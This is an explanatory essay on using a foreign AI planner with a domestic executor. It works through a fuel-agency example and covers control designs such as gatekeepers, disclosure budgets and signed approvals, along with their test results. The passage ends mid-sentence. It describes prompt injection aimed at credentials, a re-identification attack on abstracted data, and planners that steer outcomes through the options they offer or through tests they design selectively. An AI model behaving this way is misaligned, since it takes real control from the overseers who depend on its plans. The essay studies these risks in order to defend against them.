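# Planning with a foreign AI model and acting with a domestic system: who is in control?

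## What does it mean to plan in one country and act in another?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can act, for instance by querying a database, sending a message or ordering a delivery. The model works out what to do and the software does it. One company can run both parts, or they can be split between countries. A ministry, a bank or an army can rent the model from a firm abroad and keep the acting software at home. The foreign model is then the planner, which turns a goal into a sequence of steps or a set of options. The domestic system and the people who run it are the executor, which holds the credentials, such as passwords and keys, and carries out or refuses the steps.

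Mixed systems of this kind are common. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes real-world AI systems as hybrids in which a country controls some layers and depends on foreign suppliers for others, a condition it calls "partial sovereignty". Much of the reason is cost. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the relevant computing power, and the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Most states that want a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at a given time, will therefore use a foreign one.

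A hypothetical national fuel agency faces a shortage. It has a dwindling stock spread over many depots, a fleet of tanker trucks, and more requests from hospitals, farms, bus companies and power stations than it can meet. It asks a hosted foreign model to allocate the fuel, then its own system checks the plan and dispatches the trucks. Companies already sell every component the agency would need.

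### How the loop runs

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the mechanism. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are operations the model may request. In the fuel agency the exchange would go like this:

1. The agency's software sends the model the goal (keep essential users supplied for seven days) and the list of tools: read depot stocks, read requests, dispatch a truck.
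2. The model outputs a structured request, say for the stocks at the northern depots.
3. The agency's software runs the query and sends back the figures.
4. The model outputs another request, this time to dispatch a truck with 20,000 litres to a hospital.
5. The software compares that request with the agency's rules, and a duty officer may look at it too. Either the truck leaves or the model receives a refusal and continues from there.
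6. The cycle ends when the model outputs a final answer instead of a request.

Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of each tool and the results the developer's software returns, but never the code behind the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange for its own models and refers to "actions suggested by the model".

As an exception, Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search and code execution, and return the results directly to the model. The customer's software usually receives a record of what ran only afterwards. An executor can refuse only the steps that pass through it, so the fuel agency should know which of its tools run on its own machines.

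### Where to cut it, and why

Planning and acting can be separated at every request. In May 2026 Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a product that separates them this way, the "self-hosted sandbox", a closed-off computing environment on the customer's side in which the agent's commands run. According to the product's manual, Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, Anthropic puts each job in a queue, and a program on the customer's machines claims it. Claude runs on Anthropic's side and outputs requests; the customer's program runs them and posts back the results. If no such program is connected, the job waits. OpenAI had added local execution to its agent toolkit in April, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*.

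The boundary can also fall after a complete plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this pattern, "plan-then-execute", in which the planner may need no tools at all. The fuel agency can then read the whole allocation before the first truck moves, but the plan may be out of date by the time the tenth truck leaves. If the boundary falls at every request instead, the agency sees one truck at a time, and the planner receives a running account of what happened.

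The most common reason to use a foreign planner is its capability. The main alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers learned in training) so that others can run it. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 assessment by the British and American government AI institutes of one such model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated corporate network where a full break-in took 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability, and breaking into networks is very different from rationing diesel. Still, a buyer who rules out hosted models may be giving up considerable capability.

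Separating planning from acting also saves money. Del Rosario and colleagues point out that a system can call its large, expensive planner once, or occasionally to revise the plan, and leave the many small steps to a cheaper model or ordinary code.

Secrecy is a weaker reason than it first appears. Anthropic promises in its announcement that files and repositories stay inside the customer's perimeter. According to the manual, however, tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, because the model needs them to determine the next step, and transcripts are kept until the customer deletes them. So the fuel agency's database stays in the country, but every stock figure its software reads from it for the planner goes abroad.

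Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier design in which the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a malicious instruction hidden in a document only had to get Claude to read them. The company then moved the credentials out of that code's reach. This protects a customer against a misled model, but it does not by itself give the customer control of the credentials. An agency that wants final authority over its trucks needs that control too.

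The law can force a split between foreign and domestic systems where convenience would not. France uses a security qualification called SecNumCloud for cloud services that handle sensitive data. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records a sworn hearing on 13 May 2026 at which Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told a parliamentary inquiry that his company could not obtain the qualification because its nationality and capital are American. Google instead supplied technology to S3NS, a firm controlled by the French defence group Thales, in which Google has an observer's seat but no vote or veto.

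### Four facts inside the word "foreign"

Calling a planner foreign can refer to who trained it, who holds its weights, where it runs or who can update it. The same model can be foreign in some of these respects but not in others.

Training is the first stage and the one the user can do least about afterwards. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build a fully open search agent, warns that a user of an open-weight model often cannot find out what data it was trained on or whether the developer had the right to use that data. Running the model in complete isolation stops it communicating with its developer but does not help the user find out either of these things.

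Only someone who has the model's weights can run it without asking permission. A customer with hosted access uses the model over a network and never has the weights.

A data centre's location matters less to who controls it than public debate suggests. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that the countries where a data centre stands, where its operator has its headquarters and where its users are may all claim jurisdiction over it. Whether a claim gives a country control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. For example, heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that in June 2025 Microsoft's French general counsel, Anton Carniaux, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that public-sector data would never go to the US government without French consent, though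 he added that this had never happened. Microsoft's French president told the later inquiry that a US demand for content requires a judge and evidence of a serious crime. These statements are consistent and describe a small risk that the company cannot remove.

A planner that a government tests in March may behave differently in May if someone else can update it. *Sovereign AI* (2025) observes that even a model that starts out under domestic control can acquire foreign dependencies through continuous updates and links to outside services. By contrast, *Thomson* (2026), a report on further training open-weight models domestically, argues that after a few rounds the original foreign dependence is "of little relevance". The report gives no measurements to support this claim. It is plausible for control over updates, which passes to whoever keeps training the model. *Project Greenhouse* has the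 better argument about provenance, since later training does not reveal what went into the earlier training.

### Three arrangements compared

| | Hosted foreign model | Foreign open-weight model run at home | Foreign model run by its vendor in a domestic data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained it | Foreign developer | Foreign developer, with further training at home if the user wants it | Foreign developer |
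| Who holds the weights | Provider | User | Vendor, on machines inside the country |
| Where it runs | On the provider's machines, often abroad | On the user's machines | Inside the country |
| Who can update it | Provider, at any time | User | Vendor, though an installation without a network link needs someone to bring the update in |

The fuel agency has chosen a hosted model, which gives it the strongest planner with the least effort but makes the planner foreign on all four facts. An open-weight model would be domestic on three of them, but the agency would lose some capability and need a large amount of hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

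Vendor-run installations vary so much that a buyer learns little from the label. Google offers its Gemini models on equipment inside a customer's premises in two forms. In the connected form, Google's documentation refers to "Google-managed hardware" and to protecting the model weights while the model runs. The customer houses the machine but does not control what is on it. The other form is air-gapped, with no link to outside networks, and Google's *Sovereign Cloud* states that the company can neither access it remotely nor shut it down. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists three Singapore government technology agencies among the early users. The clouds operated by local partners such as S3NS fall between these two forms. Google designed them to keep working for up to twelve months after losing their connection to the company, so the partner runs the service but cannot maintain it alone indefinitely.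 Chinese firms sell something similar. CSET describes Zhipu AI marketing Chinese models together with on-premise hardware to foreign governments, which can then host the system locally while still depending on Chinese technology.

### Formal control and real control

In all three arrangements, the fuel agency can refuse to send a truck. It therefore has formal control, which is the recognised right or technical power to approve, refuse or stop an action. It may have much less real control, which is the power to determine which action happens.

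The distinction comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a superior who may choose one project or none, and a subordinate who makes recommendations. With probability *E* the superior learns what each project would bring, and she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. With probability *e* the subordinate learns the same. If he is informed and she is not, he recommends the project he likes best and she approves it, because a blind choice could turn out far worse. His favourite is worth a fraction α of *B* to her on average, where α measures how well their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, her expected gain is

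*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although she could overrule him every time.

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, the agency is the superior and the planner is the subordinate. The agency's staff understand the options well enough to choose for themselves in one allocation out of five (*E* = 0.2), and the model finds a good plan nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9). The planner's proposal then decides the outcome in 72 per cent of cases and the agency's own judgement in 20 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither has an answer and the agency allocates nothing. If α is 0.8, the agency gets about 78 per cent of the best possible result, against 20 per cent if it rejected every plan it could not assess. Approving plans without understanding them is the sensible policy here, so telling officials to be more vigilant will not do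 much unless it also raises *E*.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including overload and urgency, and a fuel shortage creates both. Their model fits a divided AI system imperfectly. It assumes a subordinate with his own career and preferences, which a language model may not have. But the language model's training, its provider's instructions and the law of the provider's country can all make its proposals differ from what the agency wants, which is enough to push α below one. Aghion and Tirole also set the value of doing nothing at zero. For the agency, parked trucks mean hospitals without generators, so refusing a proposal is worse than their formula assumes.

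### What each side can do to the other

The planner's side consists of the model, the company that runs it and any government that can give the company orders. It can withhold the service, as happened in June 2026, when a US directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers. If the user already has the weights, it can withhold only future versions. The planner's side can also observe what the executor tells it. A foreign provider that received a week of fuel requests would have a fair idea of which power stations are running low. Finally, it can steer the outcome, even unintentionally, through the options that the model offers, leaves out or recommends. For example, a model trained mostly on material about rich countries with dense road networks might undervalue a remote clinic. Running the model on domestic servers can end withholding and observation, but not steering, because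 the model's biases are in its weights.

The executor's first power is to refuse, which is also the easiest to build into software. It can also conceal information, since the model receives only what the executor sends. The agency can replace place names with codes or leave out the military depots. Concealment makes the plan worse, because the model cannot include a depot it has no record of, and the agency must then correct for the omission itself.

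The remaining power is to replace the planner with another model or with human dispatchers. Its value depends on lock-in, the dependence on a supplier when changing to another would be slow or expensive. Some lock-in comes from small technical details. For example, Anthropic recommends its own ready-made descriptions for common tools because it has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact descriptions, so Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalents a customer writes. An agency that follows this advice gets a better planner but will have more work to do if it needs to switch to a different one.

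## How do systems that do not trust their planner work?

An executor that is meant to refuse and conceal needs software to handle both on every request, because no duty officer can read a planner's output as fast as it arrives. Several research groups published such software in 2026. Their systems are split-trust designs, in which one component may only propose actions and another approves and executes them. Many of the ideas behind these designs are older than language models.

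### Two older ideas

Separation of duties is the rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. It began in accounting, where the clerk who prepares a payment should not also release it, and the US standards institute NIST lists it in its catalogue of security controls. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, compares it with the Three Departments of imperial China, where one department drafted, another reviewed and the third executed. Jing's version for AI agents has a planner that drafts actions, a gate that approves or rejects them, an executor that runs only approved actions, and an auditor that reviews the log afterwards.

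Jing also tested whether a plain instruction could replace the gate. Jing told three models from different families to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then gave them a set of cases to judge. They let through 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. So the gate has to sit outside the model, and it also has to be independent of the planner. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other". An agency that used a second copy of the foreign model to check the first copy's plans would come close to letting the model approve its own requests.

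The plan-then-execute pattern, in which the planner finishes the whole plan before the executor starts, defends instead against malicious instructions hidden in the web pages or emails an agent reads. Del Rosario and colleagues explain that an agent that plans one step at a time may follow such instructions. Once the plan is fixed, hidden text can still corrupt the content of a step, such as the body of a message, but it cannot add a step. Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend giving the executor only the tools the current step needs, and they describe an optional verifier, a person or program that inspects the plan before execution starts.

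This pattern trusts the planner and treats outside data as the danger. The fuel agency has the opposite problem, since it trusts its depot records and doubts the planner. Committing to a plan early doesn't protect the agency if the plan was bad from the start. The agency can still use the pattern's executor, which does nothing outside the plan.

### PlanTwin: planning over an abstract copy

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, set out to stop the leak described earlier, in which whatever a sandboxed agent reads for its hosted planner leaves the customer's machines. Their system, published in March 2026, gives the planner an abstract copy instead. They built it for tasks such as debugging and document review, but it would work the same way for the fuel agency. The agency's own machines would prepare the copy in four stages:

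1. **Extraction.** Local software works out what kind of thing each record is and what a plan could use it for. It does this with fixed rules or, optionally, a small language model.
2. **Redaction.** It removes names, addresses, passwords, keys and other identifiers.
3. **Generalisation.** It replaces exact values with coarse ones. A count becomes "one", "few" or "many", and a date becomes "today", "recent" or "stale".
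4. **Projection.** It writes what is left into a fixed form that has no room for free text.

A northern depot might be represented as "artifact_17", a structured record of the class "fuel depot", marked as restricted and updated today. Links such as "depends on" or "conflicts with" join the records into a graph. The planner receives only this graph and a catalogue of operations it may request.

The choice of operations affects how much work the planner does and how much data it sees. If the catalogue offers only "allocate all fuel", the local side has to do the thinking itself. If it offers "read line 42 of record 1", the planner can keep making such requests until it has most of the file. Yu and colleagues look for operations between these extremes, so that the planner decides the order of work and the local side inspects the contents. For the agency, one such operation could be "compare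 these two depots".

The planner returns a list of steps. For each step, a local program called the gatekeeper checks that the operation is allowed for that kind of record, that it will not reveal too much, and that a person has approved it if the rules require one. The gatekeeper then runs the operation on the real data. The result goes through redaction, generalisation and projection before the planner receives it. Yu and colleagues call the planner's role "advisory rather than authoritative". In the terms used earlier, the executor has formal control.

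To decide what counts as too much, the gatekeeper keeps a disclosure budget for each record. Every field has a price: 0.5 points for the kind of record, 2 for its class, 1 for its sensitivity, 0.5 for its freshness, 3 for each link to another record. If Δₜ(*o*) is the price of what the planner newly learns about record *o* in turn *t*, the running total is

*B*(*o*) = Δ₁(*o*) + Δ₂(*o*) + … + Δₜ(*o*),

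and the gatekeeper blocks any release that would push it above a limit τ(*o*). Suppose the agency sets the limit for a depot at 8 points. The four basic fields cost 4, and a link to a hospital that the depot supplies brings the total to 7. A link to a second hospital would make it 10, so the gatekeeper withholds it, and the planner allocates fuel without that connection.

### What the tests found

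Yu and colleagues wrote 60 synthetic tasks in ten domains, including debugging, database administration and security incidents, and planted passwords, keys and personal data in them. Each task came with a list of the operations a good plan should contain. The plan-quality score is the F₁ measure, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the plan's approved operations that were on the list and *R* is the share of the list that the plan covered. If the list has four operations and a plan has five approved operations, three of them on the list, then *P* is 0.6, *R* is 0.75 and the score is about 0.67.

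| Hosted planner | Full context | Ordinary redaction | PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 |

None of the planted secrets appeared in anything PlanTwin sent to a planner. Ordinary redaction, which searches the text for patterns that look like secrets, let through 16.5 per cent of them overall and 88 per cent in the coding tasks.

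Kimi K2.5 scored 0.035 points lower on plan quality with the abstract copy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three of the four planners scored higher with redacted text than with the full text, so either the secrets make their plans worse or differences of a few hundredths are mostly noise. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell too far to dismiss as noise. An agency would have to test its own planner before assuming that it can work from an abstract copy.

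A tighter budget hides more from the planner. Three-quarters of the default budget gave the same score as the whole, so an agency can hide some information without lowering the score. With half the default budget the score fell to 0.639, and with a quarter of it to 0.513. The best planner that ran entirely on a local machine, a model with one billion parameters, scored 0.567. An agency that hides enough from a powerful foreign planner can therefore end up with worse plans than it would get from a very small local model.

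The disclosure budget also runs out. When Yu and colleagues let disclosures add up over 58 consecutive tasks, the average score hardly changed, but the coding score fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because the tasks repeatedly involved the same files. The fuel agency would face the same problem, because it has the same depots every week. Eventually it must either plan without some of them or reset the budget and accept that the planner's side learns more.

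A second experiment measured what the abstract copy reveals even when it contains no secrets. An attacker received the abstract record of one file and had to pick the real file out of 15 candidates. Random guessing succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time. Knowing the kind of file raised this to 33.5 per cent, and knowing both kind and class raised it to 78.6 per cent. With all the disclosed fields, the attacker was right 94.1 per cent of the time, and more than 88 per cent of the time when there were 30 candidates.

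Yu and colleagues also prove a limit on such attacks. If at least *k* records look identical in the fields the planner has received, and the attacker's outside knowledge makes no one of them more than η times as likely as another, the chance of a correct match is at most

η / (η + *k* − 1).

With 15 identical-looking records and no outside knowledge (η = 1), this is one in fifteen, and with η = 5 it is about 26 per cent. The attack did so much better because the full set of fields left few records that looked alike. A country's largest depot, or the only one that supplies three hospitals, has no lookalikes.

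The researchers rightly conclude that the budget is essential to privacy, but they ran the attack without it. The budget might not have stopped the attack, because kind and class together use only 2.5 points, and the attack reached 78.6 per cent with those two fields alone. For the fuel agency, PlanTwin would keep passwords and exact stock figures within the domestic system, but someone who already has a list of power stations might still be able to tell which one is running low.

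### What the gap between cloud and local planners measures

The experiment's gap between 0.808 and 0.567 does not measure what a country would lose by refusing a foreign planner.

The six local planners were all small, with between 0.36 and 9 billion parameters. Three failed so badly that the software fell back on a plan with a single operation. A set of hand-written keyword rules, with no language model, scored 0.653, better than any of the six. A little more hardware can make a large difference at this size. In *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026) tested models on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps. No model with fewer than two billion parameters completed a single task when it had to run the whole job, while a 12-billion-parameter model completed 73 per cent of the standard set. That model's compressed weights take up about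 six gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone but very little for a ministry.

Three of the four "cloud" planners are also open-weight models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* and *Minimax-M2.5* list those models' weights as publicly available under a modified MIT licence, and the technical report *GLM-5* (2026) presents its model as open-weight too. Only Gemini 3 Flash has to be rented, and it made the weakest plans from the abstract copy. An agency with enough hardware could run the model that scored 0.808 itself. The gap is therefore between large and small models. Measuring dependence on a foreign provider would require comparing a hosted planner with the best model the country could run without that provider, and experiments that swap planners come closer to this.

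PlanTwin's plan-quality score may also understate how much performance suffers when the planner can't see the data. In the system that Radovič and colleagues built, a large model writes a program from the user's request alone. The user's device runs the program, and a small local model answers narrow questions along the way, such as how much a friend said she was owed. With the best of their three planners, the split system completed 60.7 per cent of the standard tasks, compared with 81.0 per cent when the same planner could read everything. That is a drop of about twenty percentage points, while PlanTwin's score fell by a few hundredths. Part of the difference may arise because their planner gets less information than PlanTwin's, with no abstract copy of the data. But they also counted finished tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues checked whether a plan named the right operations, which a fuel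 plan could do and still send the trucks to the wrong places.

Better methods may let systems hide data from the planner with less loss of accuracy. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each sensitive value with a labelled placeholder. If a user asks how much of a bank balance remains after rent, the hosted model outputs an instruction to subtract RENT from BALANCE, and the user's device fills in the numbers. A local model proposes which values to hide, but a fixed table makes every substitution, so the device can always reverse it. On three agent benchmarks, the method was on average 15 to 36 per cent more accurate than earlier designs that also divide the work between a hosted model and the user's device, and it leaked between a sixth and a half as much. The fuel agency could use it for arithmetic on stocks and requests, although the planner could still see from the labels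 what sort of value each placeholder stands for.

### Sovereign Agentic Loops: checking the reason as well as the request

PlanTwin mostly concerns what the planner receives. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, April 2026) adds a stricter check on what the planner returns. (This is Deying Yu; PlanTwin's first author is Guangsheng Yu.) The paper explicitly describes a "foreign reasoning model" connected to domestic infrastructure. Under its principle, the model should output intents, which are requests in a fixed form, and never commands.

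The model receives an obscured view of the system, *ŝ*, in which temporary tokens replace real names, and a goal, *G*. It returns an intent *i* and a justification *J*:

*M*(*ŝ*, *G*) → (*i*, *J*).

The fuel agency's planner might issue an intent to dispatch 20,000 litres from Depot-A7 to Hospital-K2, with the justification that the hospital has less than a day's supply. Domestic software then applies two tests, and the intent must pass both.

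The policy test compares the intent with fixed rules and the true state of the system, which the model has never received. A rule might forbid any dispatch that takes a depot below its emergency reserve. The consistency test compares the justification with current measurements. In He and Yu's example, a model proposes shutting down a server because its processor is overloaded, but the measured load is 15 per cent. Similarly, if the hospital's tank gauge shows five days' supply, the agency's software refuses the truck even though the dispatch breaks no rule.

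When an intent passes, the software replaces the tokens with real names and creates a credential that expires once the action is complete. It records the intent, the justification, the verdict and the action in a log. Each entry contains a hash (a short string computed from the contents) of the previous entry, which makes later tampering detectable. If any part of the process fails, the software refuses the action.

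He and Yu tested a prototype on 10,000 simulated requests to cloud infrastructure, 7,500 routine and 2,500 unsafe. The policy test stopped 93 per cent of the unsafe requests and the consistency test stopped the other 7 per cent. The routine requests went through, and the checks added a median of 12.4 milliseconds. This is good evidence that such checks are fast enough to use, but weaker evidence of safety, because the unsafe requests came from attacks on a simulated frontier model and all either broke a rule or contradicted the measurements. The checks would have let through a harmful request that did neither.

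He and Yu require the obscured view to carry no information about identities while preserving as much of the system's structure as possible. The PlanTwin attack shows how these aims can conflict. If only one depot in the country serves three hospitals and a naval base, its links to them identify it, whatever token it carries.

### Sovereign Assurance Boundary: approval that expires

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, June 2026) addresses two further problems. A series of steps can do harm even when each one looks acceptable, and an approval can outlast the facts that justified it. The paper proposes turning each approval into a signed certificate that is valid for one action and for a limited time.

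One of their four case studies is a sovereign cloud, where a national operator uses both external and domestic models for planning. An external model proposes restarting some services and exporting diagnostic data. The design would handle this as follows:

1. Local software splits the plan into typed contracts, one for each action. A contract is a structured record of the target, the conditions that must hold before and after, and the way to undo the action.
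2. A collector gathers local evidence, such as the current configuration and tags that state where data must stay. It computes a hash of this evidence, the evidence digest, which ties the decision to the facts at that moment. Sensitive details remain in the country.
3. A scorer estimates how serious the action is.
4. The policy engine rejects any contract that would break the rules on where data may be held. The export could well end here.
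5. Local validators, which are separate programs with no credentials, vote on the remaining contracts. High-stakes actions also need signatures from several human operators.
6. For each approved contract the "airlock", the component that makes the final decision, signs a certificate. It contains the contract, the evidence digest, the approvals, the policy version and an expiry time.
7. A broker, the only component that can act on the infrastructure, verifies the certificate and checks that nothing important has changed since. It then carries out the action under a domestic identity and records the outcome.

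The score in the third step is a weighted sum,

*R* = α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*,

where *B* is the number of systems affected, *P* the extra privileges needed, *D* the sensitivity of the data, *I* how hard the action is to reverse and *U* how uncertain the evidence is. The score, together with policy and law, places the action on a scale from purely advisory to prohibited. Restarting a simple service may need only an automatic policy check, exporting logs needs validators and people, and no agent may delete audit records.

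Revocation works through a counter. Every certificate carries the counter's value at the time of signing, and the broker refuses any certificate whose value is out of date. The operator can raise the counter to cancel all pending approvals in the affected area at once, but this does not undo deliveries already made. The fuel agency could raise the counter if it learned that the provider had replaced its model overnight. If the broker cannot check the current value, it refuses all high-stakes actions.

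The design handles stale approvals better than harmful sequences of steps. Each certificate covers only one contract, so the design stops a harmful sequence only if a rule or validator takes the earlier steps into account.

He and Yu describe how the system would respond in the sovereign-cloud scenario, but they did not run that scenario. They tested a prototype on a single workstation, using 500 test contracts for cloud operations, software deployment and data handling, each submitted five times. The prototype acted on simulated systems. It wrongly admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4 per cent, and it cut the number of human approvals by 68.2 per cent compared with sending everything to a person. These are useful first figures for the mechanism, but they do not measure how a real foreign planner would behave when connected to it.

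### What each design takes on trust

| | PlanTwin | Sovereign Agentic Loops | Sovereign Assurance Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the planner | Follows the rules but tries to learn secrets | Unreliable; may propose unsafe actions | May be faulty, misaligned or under an attacker's control |
| What must work at home | The four-stage projection, the gatekeeper and the filter on results | Repeatable checks and execution, complete information, and no way to act except through the domestic software | The policy engine, airlock, broker, log, revocation controller and signing keys |

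PlanTwin and the placeholder method of Yuan and colleagues both assume that the planner's side may study everything it receives but produces its plans in good faith. Security researchers call this assumption "honest-but-curious". The PlanTwin experiments therefore do not test whether a planner could steer decisions. A planner could consistently favour one region's depots without leaking any secrets, and the gatekeeper would approve its steps as long as each was a permitted operation.

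Both of the "sovereign" designs allow for a worse planner, but they demand a lot of the domestic side. Sovereign Agentic Loops assumes that the executor has all the information it needs to judge whether an intent is correct and safe. In the Aghion and Tirole model, an executor in that position would already have much of the real control, and the fuel agency rents a planner because it is not in that position. The assumption is strong, though not absurd, because checking a plan can be easier than making one. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary assumes less, since it allows for evidence that may be incomplete or false. He and Yu accept that a compromised source could sign false evidence and get an action approved. They also warn that validators with similar training may share blind spots, which is a particular risk for a country whose validators come from the same foreign supplier as its planner.

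He and Yu define sovereignty as local control over policy, evidence, signing keys, revocation, the broker's identity and the authority to execute. A country could control all six and still get every plan it carries out from abroad. If the fuel agency's planner leaves a remote clinic out of the allocation, no contract for the clinic reaches the airlock, so the domestic system has nothing to refuse.

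## Does the power to refuse a plan give the executor control?

An executor that can refuse a plan but cannot write a better one is in the same position as voters in a budget referendum. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal analysed referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes an amount and residents approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls to a level already fixed by law, perhaps last year's budget or nothing. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the agenda setter and assume that the setter wants the largest possible budget and knows what every voter would accept.

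The setter then asks for the largest amount that a majority still prefers to the fallback, and the worse the fallback, the larger that amount. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. Voters with a crumbling bridge will approve a more expensive replacement than voters with a sound one, even though a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size of new bridge in both cases. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a replacement that all of them consider too expensive.

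### The same veto with two different fallbacks

Suppose the fuel agency's possible allocations lie on a line according to how strongly they favour cities over remote districts. The agency's ideal is at 0. The planner's ideal, meaning the allocation that its training and its provider's instructions favour, is at 10. Without the planner, dispatchers would have to ration fuel by telephone, which the agency considers as bad as an allocation 4 units from its ideal.

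The agency will accept any plan up to 4. If the planner's side knows this, the planner proposes 4 and the agency approves. This example follows Romer and Rosenthal in treating indifference as a yes. The agency is then no better off than if it had never used the planner.

If the dispatchers improve until the fallback is only as bad as an outcome at 1, the planner can get no more than 1. The agency has the same veto in both cases, and only the fallback has changed. In general, if the planner's ideal is *b* away from the agency's and the fallback is as bad as an outcome *d* away, the agency's loss is

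min(*b*, *d*).

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter has no influence over the fallback, but they explain why it might want some. In the 1970s the US Congress was considering "zero-base" reviews, in which government programmes would periodically have to justify their entire budgets. Romer and Rosenthal warned that these reviews could strengthen the agencies they were meant to restrain, because few legislators would let an important programme's budget fall to zero. A planner's supplier could likewise benefit from a worse fallback. As the fuel agency's dispatchers lose practice and its software comes to depend on one model, *d* rises, and the supplier gains bargaining power without any change in the contract.

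### When the proposer is a language model

Ali (2026) tested a similar situation with AI models in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. Three copies of a model each represented a group and were told to get the best payoff for it. One copy requested a plan, another chose the only plan that all three would vote on, and if any copy voted no, every group got its fallback.

In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second group's representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer, who represented the first group, instead offered a plan worth 77 to its own group, 33 to the second and 71 to the third. The second group's representative voted no, so everyone received the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal's setter would have chosen another plan on the list, worth 57, 47 and 50, because it was the proposer's best option among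 those that could pass.

In 60 games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, the proposer offered a plan that benefited all three groups only 6 times. When Ali added a count of how many groups each plan would benefit, this rose to 31. Across both versions, the threatened group's representative prevented every loss to its group by vetoing all 83 offers that would have cost it points. The representative also asked for a mutually beneficial plan in every game, but it had no power to put one to a vote.

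These games had known payoffs and a single final offer, and copies of one model played every role. Still, they suggest that the agenda-setter problem does not require a strategic planner. A planner that ignores the agency's fallback and always proposes its own ideal, at *b*, causes the agency the same loss, min(*b*, *d*), because the agency accepts and loses *b* if *b* is smaller than *d*, and refuses and loses *d* if *b* is larger.

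The analogy with referendums is weakest in treating the plan as a single offer. A school board may have to wait months for another vote, whereas a language model can produce a new plan in a minute, and the agency can tell it what was wrong with the first. This is an advantage for the executor, but only when its staff can spot the fault, such as a clinic missing from the plan.

### What each side knows

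Romer and Rosenthal's setter knows exactly which proposals would fail. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who lacks this knowledge and may therefore do best by offering a menu. The other side can pick one option or reject them all. If a veto is likely enough, the proposer should offer the full range of options, and the party with the veto often gets its first choice. The fuel agency therefore has a reason to keep its fallback private and ask for several plans. Hiding its priorities as well would be riskier, because the planner could not take them into account.

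The agency may also be wrong about its own fallback. If nobody has tried to work without the planner for years, the agency may believe that the fallback is as bad as an outcome at 4 when it is really only as bad as an outcome at 1. It will then accept a plan at 4 and lose 3 points unnecessarily. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will refuse a plan at 3 and end up with a fallback as bad as 4.

A proposer can exploit this kind of uncertainty without lying. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, let the proposer design a test of its own proposal. Here is a simpler example than theirs. The fallback is as bad as 4, and a plan is equally likely to turn out good, at 2, or bad, at 8. The average is 5, so the agency refuses. The planner's side now supplies a simulation that passes every good plan and half of the bad ones, and it openly states this error rate. Two thirds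 of the plans that pass are good, so their average is

(2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 8) = 4,

and the agency accepts them. It used to approve nothing and now approves three plans in four, yet on average it is no better off. Kim and colleagues find that, in their model, the proposer needs nothing more elaborate than a test with two possible results. Revealing only part of the truth pays when the two sides' aims are likely to be far enough apart. A fuel agency should therefore be wary of judging a plan by tests that the planner's own supplier designed.

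### A second planner

Suppose the agency also consults a second planner, whose ideal is −10 and which favours remote districts as strongly as the first favours cities. If the first proposes 4, the second can win with −3, which is closer to the agency's ideal of 0. The first can then win with 2, and the process continues until both propose 0. Competition between the planners gives the agency its ideal outcome, even though neither shares its aims.

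If the second planner's ideal is also at 10 and both suppliers care only about the outcome, competition may not help. A planner that proposed 3 would win, but its supplier would prefer the outcome at 4. A second planner with the same kind of bias helps only if its bias is smaller. For example, a planner with its ideal at 3 would propose 3, and the agency would accept.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a more general condition for competition to work. Each AI provider has a utility function *U*ᵢ, which measures how much it values each outcome, and the user has her own, *u*. They require that some weighted mix of the providers' functions comes close to the user's:

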